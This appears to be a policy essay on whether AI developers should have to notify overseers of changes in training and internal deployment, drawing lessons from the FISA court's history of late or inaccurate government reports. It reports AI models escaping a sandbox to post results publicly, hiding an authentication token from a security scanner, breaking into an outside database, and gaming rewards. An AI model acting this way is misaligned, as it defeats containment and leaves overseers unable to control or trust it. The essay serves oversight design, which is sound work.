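# When AI developers must tell overseers that they have changed how they train or deploy models

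## What a duty to notify is, and what it would cover at an AI developer

A notification duty is an obligation, in law or by agreement, to tell an overseer some fact by a set time. The overseer may be a regulator, a court, or an evaluator who acts for the public. The notifying party can proceed after sending the notice, without waiting for approval. At a company that builds advanced AI models, the duty would cover changes in how the company trains those models and uses them internally.

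For example, while OpenAI was training a new version of Codex, its coding agent that writes, runs and repairs software with little supervision, researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. OpenAI described this in its announcement of the finished model, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of what developers already publish. While the run was under way, outsiders could not have distinguished it from one that only human engineers looked after. The scale of such work can also change quickly. OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in about six months, and released the figure afterwards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A notification duty would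 settle in advance whether OpenAI had to report such changes sooner, and to whom.

### How developers make a model and put it to work

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a huge amount of text and code through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer sets the model tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The score is called the reward, and what it measures matters a great deal. If a coding task rewards the model whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to write good code, or it may learn some other way to make the tests pass. In November 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI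 face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff at both companies were worried that this kind of training can teach advanced systems to game their rewards and get round guardrails.

A training method is the set of choices about how to train a model: the data, the objective, the reward signal, the practice environments and the tools the model may use in them. It doesn't include the amount of computing power, and two runs that use the same amount can differ in every one of these choices. This is a problem for oversight because frontier regulation often uses computing power to decide which models to scrutinize, and a developer can rewrite the reward without using any more or less of it.

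Staff usually get the model well before customers do. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 but opened it to the public only in early 2024. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes both cases and notes that public evidence on the subject is thin. Anthropic has since provided some evidence. It gave its Mythos Preview model a 24-hour round of alignment stress tests before letting staff use it widely, and it said that staff used it widely in the later stages of the model's own development.

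The deployment method covers the tasks those staff give the model, its permissions, how long it works alone, and the monitoring and human review around it. Stix and colleagues sort permissions roughly into access, write and execute. A model that reads the company's code and suggests a correction can do far less than one that writes the correction, runs it and merges it into the code that will train the next model, even if their weights are identical. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" variants, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which companies do not offer to the public.

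### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment, and the definition affects which changes a duty to notify would cover. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside the lab, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Such a model counts even if customers can use it too. The privileged tasks they list include AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

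If OpenAI's researchers used the commercially available version of Codex on a training run, Charnock and colleagues would count that as internal deployment, but it would not qualify under the exclusive-use definition because anyone can buy access. The reverse can also happen. Meta kept a system called TestGen-LLM in-house and used it on the software behind Instagram and Facebook. That is clearly exclusive use, but it is a privileged task only if "AI development infrastructure" is stretched to include the software behind those apps.

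A notification duty should probably start by covering all use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. If the duty covered only unreleased models, a company could release a model on Monday and give it control of a training pipeline on Tuesday without having to report the change. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses a similar definition, which requires only that the provider make the model or system available for use within its own organisation. This wide definition also covers a recruiter who asks the company chatbot to tidy up an email, so a further test is needed to separate that kind of use from control of a training pipeline.

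Charnock and colleagues use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can use. Outsiders have special difficulty judging what these models can do, and there may soon be more of them. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because a public release requires safety classifiers, legal work and product design, which slow down a company that mainly wants its best model for building the next one. If he is right, the competing definitions will cover mostly the same systems among the most capable models, and the choice between definitions will matter less there.

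### Notice, approval, incident reports, disclosure and evaluation

A duty to notify is easy to confuse with related requirements, including the stronger one of prior approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sketched a law for frontier AI on 30 November 2026. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it would have government agencies or authorised third parties test models and let them block those that pose an unacceptable risk. A developer that owes only notice can proceed once it has filed, and overseers who object to what the notice contains must use some other power, if they have one.

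Incident reporting begins when something goes wrong. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If Codex had debugged its successor's training run without mishap, there would have been nothing to report under that rule. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues more generally that such reports capture failures but not the ordinary operations preceding them, so a regulator has no baseline for recognizing a worrying departure.

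Public disclosure goes to everyone, often on the company's own timetable. Anthropic disclosed its postponement of a training run this way. Its share prospectus of 26 October 2026 mentioned the delay among the risk factors, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and Amodei presented it to a general audience five weeks later. The prospectus was a legal document, but it was written for potential investors. A safety regulator could read it like anyone else, but had no right to more detail.

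An evaluator tests a model, or the arrangements around it, and reports findings about risk. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, did this in 2026 when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. A notice may contain no findings about risk, and may simply alert an evaluator to something new to examine.

The categories overlap in practice. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter, which is a notification duty on a fixed schedule.

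### The argument for telling an overseer

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, gave an early statement of the case, built on what they called the information deficit between industry and government. They wanted developers to describe current and upcoming training runs to government, including the data, the training techniques and the reward functions, and to keep those details from competitors. Applied to changes of method, the reasoning goes like this:

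1. How a developer trains and deploys a model affects how dangerous the model is.
2. Only the developer sees those methods change.
3. An overseer cannot act on what it does not know.
4. So the developer should tell the overseer.

The claim that methods affect risk has the most direct evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that it had built to work alone for very long stretches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* recounts how researchers told the model to post some results only on Slack, the office messaging service. The model spent over an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, retrained the model to hold on to instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can shut it down. According to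 OpenAI, the only source for these events, letting the model run unattended for hours brought out behaviour that safety tests before deployment had missed, and the changes to training and monitoring made the model safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) generalises from this kind of experience that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back. Amodei, who runs an AI company, also says that good choices can make the risks very small. One can reject that claim and still accept that the risks depend on what developers do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's best standard woefully inadequate, but grants that developers can certainly make the risks much worse by getting things wrong.

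Some sceptics object that companies test unreleased products on their own premises all the time, and that whatever breaks there is the company's problem. Transformer illustrates this fairly with the example of General Motors staff wrecking souped-up pickup trucks inside a locked arena. The comparison fits much internal use of AI, but it failed badly in July 2026, when OpenAI models on an internal cyber test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and happened to hold the test's answers. Anthropic itself now says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The objection supports leaving trivial uses out of the duty, but it is a weak reason to have no duty at all.

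Almost no one outside a developer sees when its methods change. Kwon and Casper observe that a public release produces signals such as user reports, independent research, press coverage and attention from rivals, while internal use produces none of these. Outsiders do sometimes learn of internal work. In March 2026 they learned of Mythos because Anthropic had misconfigured its website software and left nearly 3,000 internal documents open, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Data centres are harder to hide. Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that satellite data can reveal their gas turbines or links to power stations. But the changes that matter here leave the fewest traces, and satellite data cannot reveal a reward function or the fact that an agent now approves its own code.

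An overseer needs knowledge in order to act. A bill before the US Congress would let officials demand code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper point out that officials cannot use this power until they know which company to ask and about which system, and that they have no way to find this out for purely internal systems. Early knowledge is useful even to an overseer with no power to forbid anything. For example, Belfield writes that it lets evaluators have staff ready when training ends and lets national cyber agencies help protect the computing cluster from spies and saboteurs. He writes that before such arrangements, governments first learned of powerful new models from corporate blog posts.

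Most sceptics reject the argument's last premise, that the benefits of notice outweigh its drawbacks. Belfield addresses three of their objections: notice could be a burden, it could increase risk by exposing security arrangements, and it could give away trade secrets. He replies to the first that a company about to start a frontier training run already has the dates, the compute estimate and the risk forecast, so writing them down costs a small fraction of what the run costs. To address the other two, he proposes publishing little and giving the details only to governments.

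His reply on burden is convincing for the case he had in mind, a large pre-training run that a company plans long in advance. It is less convincing for internal deployment. Kwon and Casper describe in-house systems that engineers may retrain, connect to new tools and split into variants without any release date or version number. A notice for each of those steps would overwhelm both developers and overseers with paperwork, and Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could discourage legitimate research. The strength of his reply on trade secrets depends on who receives the notice. Kolt and colleagues ask for agencies that can protect and understand the information they receive, and they concede that governments would have to build much of that capacity.

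Other sceptics doubt that overseers could rely on what developers tell them. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches replies that outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic keeps to this, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capability work and which as exempt safety work. The same complaint would apply to a notice that nobody could check. Charnock and colleagues admit that the contents of a report may be hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. That seems optimistic, since a record embarrasses a company only if someone later finds out what really happened.

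Whoever drafts a duty must therefore decide five things, which the Codex case helps illustrate. The trigger is the event that makes notice due, which might be the moment an agent first works on a live training run, or only the moment it can change that run without a human's approval. The reporting clock sets how many days the company has to report and what starts the count. The content could be just a statement that the agent has a new job, or it could also cover the agent's permissions and the safeguards around it. The recipient could be a state agency, an evaluator inside the company or, for some of the information, the public. The duty also needs a means of checking, such as a right to read the agent's logs or question the engineers. US intelligence agencies have had to settle similar matters with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises certain surveillance in secret,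 and they often told the court about new techniques late.

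## How a surveillance court is told of new techniques, and why it was often told late

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 so that federal agencies would need a judge's approval to wiretap people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven judges from the federal trial courts, and they take week-long turns on duty in Washington. They work in secret and usually hear only the government's side, because warning a suspected spy about a wiretap would defeat its purpose.

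Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the routine in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government sends a near-final draft of its application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer reviews the draft, telephones the Justice Department with questions and writes an analysis for the judge, who can approve the application, attach conditions or call a hearing. Walton objected that the court's approval rate of over 99%, often cited by people who call it a rubber stamp, covers only final applications, after the government has amended or dropped the weak ones. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it.

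After 2001 the court began to supervise whole surveillance programmes, a harder job than reviewing wiretap applications. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad without bringing each target to the court. The judges instead review general procedures, including "minimization procedures", which limit what an agency may collect, keep, search and share about Americans whose messages it picks up incidentally.

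A judge who has approved such procedures cannot watch analysts follow them. According to *Institutional Lack of Candor*, a critical primer from the advocacy group Demand Progress, the court cannot independently verify compliance and must rely on the government to report its own violations. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) on a telephone records programme, Judge Walton wrote that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme. Ten years later, the court held in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* that the government owes it a "heightened duty of candor" when no opposing party is present.

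The reports come from lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who represent the agencies before the court and also help audit them. The lawyers therefore act as a check between the analysts and the court, although they work for the same government as the analysts.

### The rule on new techniques

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2006) took effect that February. Under Rule 10, before the government requests authorisation to use a new surveillance or search technique, it must send the court a memorandum that covers:

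- how the technique works
- the circumstances in which the agency is likely to use it
- the legal issues it apparently raises
- the minimization procedures the agency proposes to apply.

The memorandum was due no later than the first application to use the technique. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010), this requirement became Rule 11, and the judges moved the deadline slightly earlier, to the first *proposed* application, the draft that normally arrives at least seven days before a ruling. They also added a requirement for existing techniques. If an agency wants to use one in a new setting, the government must identify any new problems this raises, including problems with minimization, and explain how it will address them. Both versions separately require notice of any issue the court has not seen before, including a novel issue of technology.

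Much of this drafting is sensible because the memorandum can be short, the judge hears about the technique before approving its use, and there is time to ask questions. Walton wrote that the court typically calls for its legal staff to meet with the government when a new technique comes up.

The trigger is less satisfactory, because the duty begins with a request to the court. Someone at the agency must first decide that its plan needs permission, and then that the technique is new. The rules define neither "new" nor "technique". If the agency believes that an authorisation it already holds covers a changed practice, it drafts neither a request nor a memorandum.

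Renewals partly fill this gap. The telephone records programme needed new approval roughly every 90 days, and Walton noted that a Section 702 application typically includes a cover filing that identifies changes since the last application. But the lawyers who write it can list only the changes they know about.

### The rule on mistakes

A separate rule covers errors and violations. It was part of Rule 10 in 2006 and became Rule 13 in 2010. The government must "immediately" tell the judge in writing if it discovers that it misstated or left out a material fact in something it sent to the court, or that an agency used an authority in a way that broke the court's terms. It must describe the facts, any changes it has made or proposes, and what it will do with information that the agency should not have.

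The government must report a violation "immediately" after discovering it, so a violation that nobody has discovered can continue for years without making the government late. The rule also treats the government as if it were one person. An engineer may know exactly what a system does without knowing that the court forbade it, while the lawyer who knows the court's order may never have seen the system. In that situation, it is hard to say when the government discovered the violation.

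Notification lag, the time between a change and the moment the overseer knows enough to act on it, has several stages. After an agency changes a practice, someone who might report the change has to detect it, and someone has to recognise that it is reportable. The government then files a notice, which the judges have to understand before they can act. Rule 13 limits only the time between discovery and notice.

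### The alert list, 2006 to 2009

On 24 May 2006 the court first allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. These records, called metadata, show which number called which, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people no one was investigating. The court therefore let analysts query the archive with a telephone number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to a terrorist organisation.

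The NSA already kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Each day its computers compared the incoming call records with this list and flagged the matches. By January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed the suspicion test.

The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) later reconstructed what happened. On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's order, NSA operational staff asked the agency's lawyers to agree to a draft of the procedures for the alert list. A close reading of the draft showed that the list held both approved and unapproved numbers. The lawyers agreed to the draft but stressed that analysts could trace a number's contacts through the archive only if the number had passed the test, and the NSA built the system to enforce that restriction. Nobody seems to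 have thought that comparing unapproved numbers with incoming records needed much analysis.

On 18 August, the NSA sent the court its first report on the programme, in which it wrongly stated that a foreign number went on the alert list only if it met the suspicion standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and none of them corrected the statement. The agency made a similar statement in every later report, up to December 2008. The totals were also wrong. The 27,090 numbers in the last report were the approved entries in a different register, which the NSA used to record its suspicion decisions.

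Justice Department lawyers found out at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009. They emailed the agency that day to check their understanding. The agency confirmed it on 14 January, and the lawyers notified the court the next day. The NSA tried to fix the software, failed, and shut the process down on 24 January. On 2 March Walton barred the agency from querying the records for intelligence purposes without case-by-case permission, except to prevent an imminent threat to life.

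The improper comparisons had been going on for almost 32 months when the court received notice. The Justice Department accounted for six days of that time, from the briefing to the notice.

The court's order restricted access to "archived data", and the NSA explained that some staff took this to mean only data already stored in its analytical databases, not records still on their way in. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive the records and so could have made the court's safeguard optional. He also doubted that terminology was the root of the problem. The NSA had said that the alert procedures resembled those it used elsewhere, which suggested to him that it had simply treated these records like any others it collected.

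The agency also told the court that the people who reviewed the August 2006 report never fully understood what the others meant by its terms, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The Justice Department denied that anyone had wilfully broken the order or tried to deceive the court. Walton replied that, whatever the cause, the false descriptions had for more than two years kept the government and the court from remedying daily violations.

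His order also records smaller breaches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts queried the telephone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that no one had put through the suspicion test. The government reported this to the court on 17 October, about six months later. The NSA changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately. Even so, two analysts ran improper queries with another 280 numbers between about 10 December 2008 and 23 January 2009. The court heard about these on 26 January, by which time the agency knew what this kind of violation looked like and was searching for it.

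On 18 February NSA staff discovered another tool that had been querying the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. They discovered it only because the NSA's director had ordered an end-to-end review of the system after the alert list came to light. The government told the court about the tool eight days after staff found it.

### Bundled messages, 2007 to 2011

The NSA's "upstream" collection takes internet communications from the cables and switches that carry them. Analysts supply a selector, such as a foreign target's email address, and the equipment picks out traffic that contains it. The judges had approved this collection without knowing that the equipment acquired whole "transactions", which can hold one message or several. If any message in a transaction contained the selector, the NSA received the others too, including messages between Americans that had nothing to do with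 the target.

Demand Progress dates this collection from 2007. The approach of a yearly renewal seems to have prompted the government to disclose it, along with some lesser violations. The first court filing in the chronology in emptywheel's *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017), a post on a national security blog, is a notice of two upstream overcollection violations on 19 April 2011. The government submitted its renewal papers over the next three days. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later recorded that the government first disclosed that upstream collection took entire transactions in a letter of 2 May.

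The government called this letter a "clarification" but filed it under Rule 13(a), which covers misstatements and omissions of material fact. It had therefore at least accepted that its earlier account was materially incomplete.

The judges needed months to understand what they had been told. emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013) lists an extension and a set of questions from the court on 9 May, and the government's answers on 1 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes further written answers, meetings with court staff and a hearing, in a process that continued into September. The NSA also reviewed a sample of its upstream collection by hand to find out what it contained. Judge John Bates ruled on 3 October, five months after the letter.

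He found that the NSA's procedures for these bundles broke both the surveillance statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Upstream collection was bringing in more than 50,000 purely domestic communications a year, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by the privacy group EPIC. In a follow-up order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2011) noted that it had not considered the bundles in any of its earlier authorisations. It told the government to explain whether a criminal ban on using unauthorised surveillance applied to what the NSA had already gathered.

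Bates did not stop the collection. The government submitted amended procedures on 31 October, and on 30 November the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that they had corrected the deficiencies. According to a later opinion of the court, the NSA continued the collection without interruption, but with more checks on how analysts used the bundles and a default retention limit of two years instead of five. The public learned of the rulings in August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked documents about other NSA programmes (Savage 2017, *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case*).

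It is less clear whether there was concealment with the bundles than with the government's account of the alert list. Georgetown Law, which keeps a collection of the court's opinions, summarises the 2011 ruling as holding that the NSA "misled the Court". An agency can mislead a court by lying or by giving it a wrong description that the agency believes.

### Searches of upstream data, 2011 to 2017

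After the 2011 ruling, the rules allowed NSA analysts to search some Section 702 data using an American's name, phone number or email address. The rules barred these searches in upstream data because it was likely to contain purely domestic messages, but analysts ran them anyway for about five years.

The court knew some of this. Demand Progress notes that the NSA began to disclose "many" such searches as early as 2013. When the agency's compliance staff looked more closely in 2015 and 2016, they found searches in systems not connected to the NSA's audit system, and upstream data that was labelled as another programme's and so received no special protection. Analysts using one query tool broke the rules 85% of the time. An inspector general's review, summarised by Lawfare, found the problem "widespread" in every period it examined.

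On 24 October 2016 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court orally that the non-compliance was significant. It followed up in writing on 26 October. The court noted that the judge would otherwise have had to finish reviewing that year's certifications that day. The government had not previously disclosed the full scope of the searches. At a hearing on 26 October, Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue.

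In January 2017 the government offered a partly technical explanation. Some tools searched several datasets at once and included upstream data unless analysts opted out each time. An opt-in would have protected analysts who forgot. According to the blog emptywheel, which quotes the court's opinion on this point, a lack of candour may not have been the main problem. In the blog's view, the NSA's upstream searches were out of control by 2015 at the latest, and the agency had no standard for deciding when repeated violations meant that a system needed immediate correction.

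That criticism also points to a gap in Rule 13. The rule requires an agency to report each breach it knows about, but it does not set a point at which the agency must investigate the pattern and report that too. An agency can therefore report each improper search as it finds it while the overseer remains unaware that the whole system is failing.

The NSA eventually gave up "about" collection, which took in messages that mentioned a target's selector even if the target had neither sent nor received them. Such collection had made upstream searches more likely to return domestic messages. Collyer ruled on the revised arrangements on 26 April 2017, six months after the first oral notice.

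| Step | Alert list | Bundled messages | Upstream searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | May 2006 | 2007, according to Demand Progress | After the 2011 ruling |
| Detection | 9 January 2009, by the Justice Department | By spring 2011 | In part from 2013, more fully in 2015–16 |
| Recognition as reportable | 9–15 January 2009 | By 2 May 2011 | Some cases from 2013, full scope by October 2016 |
| Notice | 15 January 2009 | 2 May 2011 | 24 October 2016 for the full scope |
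| Understanding | January–March 2009 | May–September 2011 | October 2016–April 2017 |
| Action by the court | 2 March 2009 | 3 October and 30 November 2011 | 26 April 2017 |

The detection and recognition dates are less certain than the others. They mark when someone in a position to report the problem appears to have understood it, and individual engineers or analysts may well have known the relevant facts earlier.

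Similar trouble later arose at the FBI, which also searches Section 702 data. EPIC lists a November 2020 opinion in which the court described an audit that found 40 queries about Americans, from 2019 and 2020, that the FBI had used in domestic criminal investigations without the required court approval. In September 2021, after years of receiving reports on FBI searches, the court found that the government's reporting on them "strains credulity", the same words Walton had used in 2009. It ordered more information about what the bureau was doing to apply the standard properly.

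### When the court heard first

The record looks better where the government went to the court before using a technique. EPIC mentions a novel and "highly sensitive technique" that the government asked to use for collection under Section 702. The court took advice on the request from an *amicus curiae*, an outside expert with a security clearance. The judges had no chance to take such advice before the NSA used the alert list, because they learned how it worked only after it had been running for more than two and a half years. EPIC does not give the outcome of the Section 702 request, so the case suggests little more than that prior notice gets the court independent advice.

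In a September 2021 ruling, the court approved the government's applications for a novel kind of physical search. It expected the search to pick up data unrelated to the targets, so it ordered the FBI to destroy that data. The court could make this a condition of approval because it knew about the problem beforehand, whereas Bates had to work out what to do with years of messages that the NSA had already collected.

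A 2015 law created a system for the court to appoint outside advisers, called amici, but the court had appointed them only 29 times by the end of 2023. A 2024 law confines them to issues the court identifies. EPIC thinks this restriction goes against the purpose of having amici, because a technical expert is often best placed to notice an issue the judge has missed.

Peter Swire, a law professor who has worked on surveillance policy, views the court much more favourably than Demand Progress or EPIC do. In Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, he argues that declassified rulings show independent and effective oversight. He points to serious consequences for the NSA, which abandoned an internet metadata programme, deleted its upstream data from before October 2011, and temporarily lost access to one of its own databases. He also describes compliance reporting as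 timely and reliable. The consequences show that the court did not simply approve whatever it received, but they all came after it was told. The three cases above support the critics on how long the court took to find out.

The two successes also reflect a selection effect, because in both the government already knew that its technique was new and that it needed permission. Rule 11 works well in that situation, but these cases provide little evidence of how often an agency uses something new without recognising that it is new.

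### What caused the delays

In January 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) took the suspicion of concealment seriously enough to ask who in the executive branch had known what was on the alert list, and to raise the possibility of contempt proceedings. The evidence for a deliberate cover-up is weak, because the NSA had volunteered a description of the list, its lawyer had asked for corrections, and the Justice Department reported the truth within a week of hearing it. It is still troubling that the NSA's legal office agreed to one version of the list in May 2006 and sent the court a contradictory one in August.

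Misunderstanding between engineers and lawyers explains much more of that case. The operational staff knew which numbers the computers compared, and the lawyers knew the court's standard, but the two groups used "archived data" and "alert list" without checking that they meant the same thing. A document that seemed to settle the matter then went into the file, and later reports copied it. Each renewal should have been an opportunity to check the description against the system, but more than two years of renewals passed before a question from the Justice Department at a meeting exposed the mismatch.

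The bundled messages look like a similar failure combined with a poor trigger for notice, although there is less evidence about who knew what. The government had told the court about upstream collection, so it was not clearly introducing a new technique, and Rule 11 did not clearly require it to describe the unit of data that the equipment took, which turned out to be the most important fact about the programme. To prevent this, a drafter would require a description of how the system behaves, with examples of what it collects, as well as a notice when someone decides that a technique is new.

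An unclear rule is a poor excuse for the upstream searches, because the prohibition was explicit and the NSA already knew that analysts were breaking it. Badly designed tools explain why the analysts kept doing so, but not why the court didn't get an account of the full scope until two days before its deadline. Collyer's complaint about candour fits the evidence better here than in the other two cases, even if emptywheel is right that the agency itself had also failed to face up to the pattern.

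These causes call for different remedies. Heavier penalties might have produced the 2016 notice sooner. If the government's account is accurate, they would have done less about the alert list, because the people responsible did not believe they had anything to report. In that case, the NSA needed someone who understood both the court's order and the software, and who had the authority to inspect the system before signing a report about it. Walton moved in this direction in 2009, when he required affidavits that the NSA had tested its technical fixes and found them successful. He had concluded that introducing new software did not show that the NSA had solved a problem.

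### What carries over to AI developers

An overseer of AI developers would similarly depend on self-reporting. The earlier example of Codex helping with its successor's training run suggests how an honest mistake might happen. Suppose a company's lawyers tell a regulator that engineers approve every change to the training code, but the engineers let an agent merge small fixes by itself and don't count those as changes. Everyone involved could believe the statement, and the regulator would be wrong about the agent's permissions, perhaps until someone asked the engineers.

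False reassurance may be worse than silence. Walton's court kept renewing the telephone programme based on a description that was wrong from the start, and having that description gave it a reason not to ask questions. AI developers therefore need a duty to correct earlier notices as well as a duty to report new methods, and the deadline for corrections shouldn't depend entirely on when an error is discovered. The court's renewals suggest also setting a fixed date on which someone must compare the last notice with the system as it now runs. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk under California's SB 53 could be an occasion for that comparison.

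Overseers also need time to understand what they are told. The court took five months to rule after the letter about bundled messages, even with an expert staff, a cooperative process and a programme that stayed roughly the same throughout. OpenAI expanded its internal AI coding a hundredfold in about six months. An overseer who needed as long as Bates did might finish with an accurate picture of a system that the company had already replaced. How long outsiders have waited for AI developers to tell them about changes is a separate question, with a much shorter record.

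The biggest difference is that the FISC can refuse or withdraw permission, while an overseer who is owed only notice cannot. An agency needs the court's authorisation, so it has to come to the court and answer questions if it wants a renewal. Walton could take away access to the telephone records until the government restored his confidence. Rule 11 makes notice part of a request for permission. A developer that only has to give notice never makes that request, so its duty would have to begin with something that happens inside the company, such as giving an agent control of a training pipeline. The four headings of the court's memorandum would also need adapting.

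The FISC also supervises a government, where a separate Justice Department, inspectors general and a criminal ban on using unlawfully gathered surveillance back up the NSA's filings. An AI company may have an internal audit team, but its lawyers and engineers answer to the same chief executive, and its competitors would like to read its notices. An AI regulator may have some advantages, though. It can have technical inspectors, and lawmakers can let it fine a company, which is easier than getting one part of a government to punish another.

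The harm from late notice may also be harder for an AI developer to repair. The NSA could delete the messages it should not have collected, and eventually it did. But if a developer had used a badly supervised agent to help train its next model, deleting a log would not undo the agent's influence. The developer might have to retrain the model, and by then it might already be using that model to build another.

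## How long outsiders waited to learn of changes and incidents at AI developers

The comparable record for AI developers covers little more than a year. Most of its firm dates are for incidents in which a model broke into a system or sent something it should not have, and only a few are for changes in training or deployment methods. The incident dates show how quickly a company notices what its models are doing and how long it then takes to tell anyone. They are weaker evidence about a duty to report new methods, because a company could report break-ins promptly and say nothing about how it trains its models.

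### Changes of method

The best-documented change is OpenAI's use of the long-running model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub, but even there important dates are missing. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had restored limited access to the model "several weeks" earlier, but it did not say when it had started using the model internally or when it had paused that use. The public therefore learned of the restart several weeks after it happened and of the pause after a longer delay, whose length outsiders cannot calculate.

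Outsiders already knew that the model existed, because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The results on GitHub concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Several contestants saw the post before OpenAI closed it, and they built on the technique. But they would not have learned from the post that a model had broken out of its sandbox to put it there.

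An overseer would have wanted to know about the pause because of what caused it. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model for using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI decided that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, so it added the whole-session monitor. From then on, any description of the old safeguards that an overseer held would have been out of date.

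Dates are also missing for Claude Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that staff used it widely in "the later stages of its development", which could mean weeks or months before the announcement.

In two further cases, the companies themselves seem not to have known what methods they were using. OpenAI reads its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, to catch bad behaviour. It tries not to penalise bad reasoning during training, because a model might then learn to hide it. According to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*, OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of this reasoning, which affected models it had already released.

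Anthropic uses contractors who chat with its models to provide human feedback. Its bioweapon filters were still missing from those chats when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low" in that report. It has since corrected the rating to "low", explaining that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It thinks the missing filters are very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short.

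A duty to report that begins when a company decides to change its methods would not have exposed either error, because apparently nobody had decided to change anything. The Anthropic case also resembles the NSA's alert list, on a smaller scale, because an incorrect document reassured outsiders.

Companies can be quicker to disclose changes that tighten their safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and containment in training while the company was still working on them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reported that in October Anthropic announced it was cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, apparently as soon as it had decided to. Two examples are weak evidence, but a company has an obvious reason to announce new safeguards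 early and to delay announcing that it has given its models more freedom.

### Incidents

The table shows separately how long a developer took to detect an incident and how long it then took to tell the affected party, or the public if the developer identified no affected party. Dates are in 2026 unless another year appears, and a dash marks an unknown date or interval.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Days to detect | Days from detection to notice |
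|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
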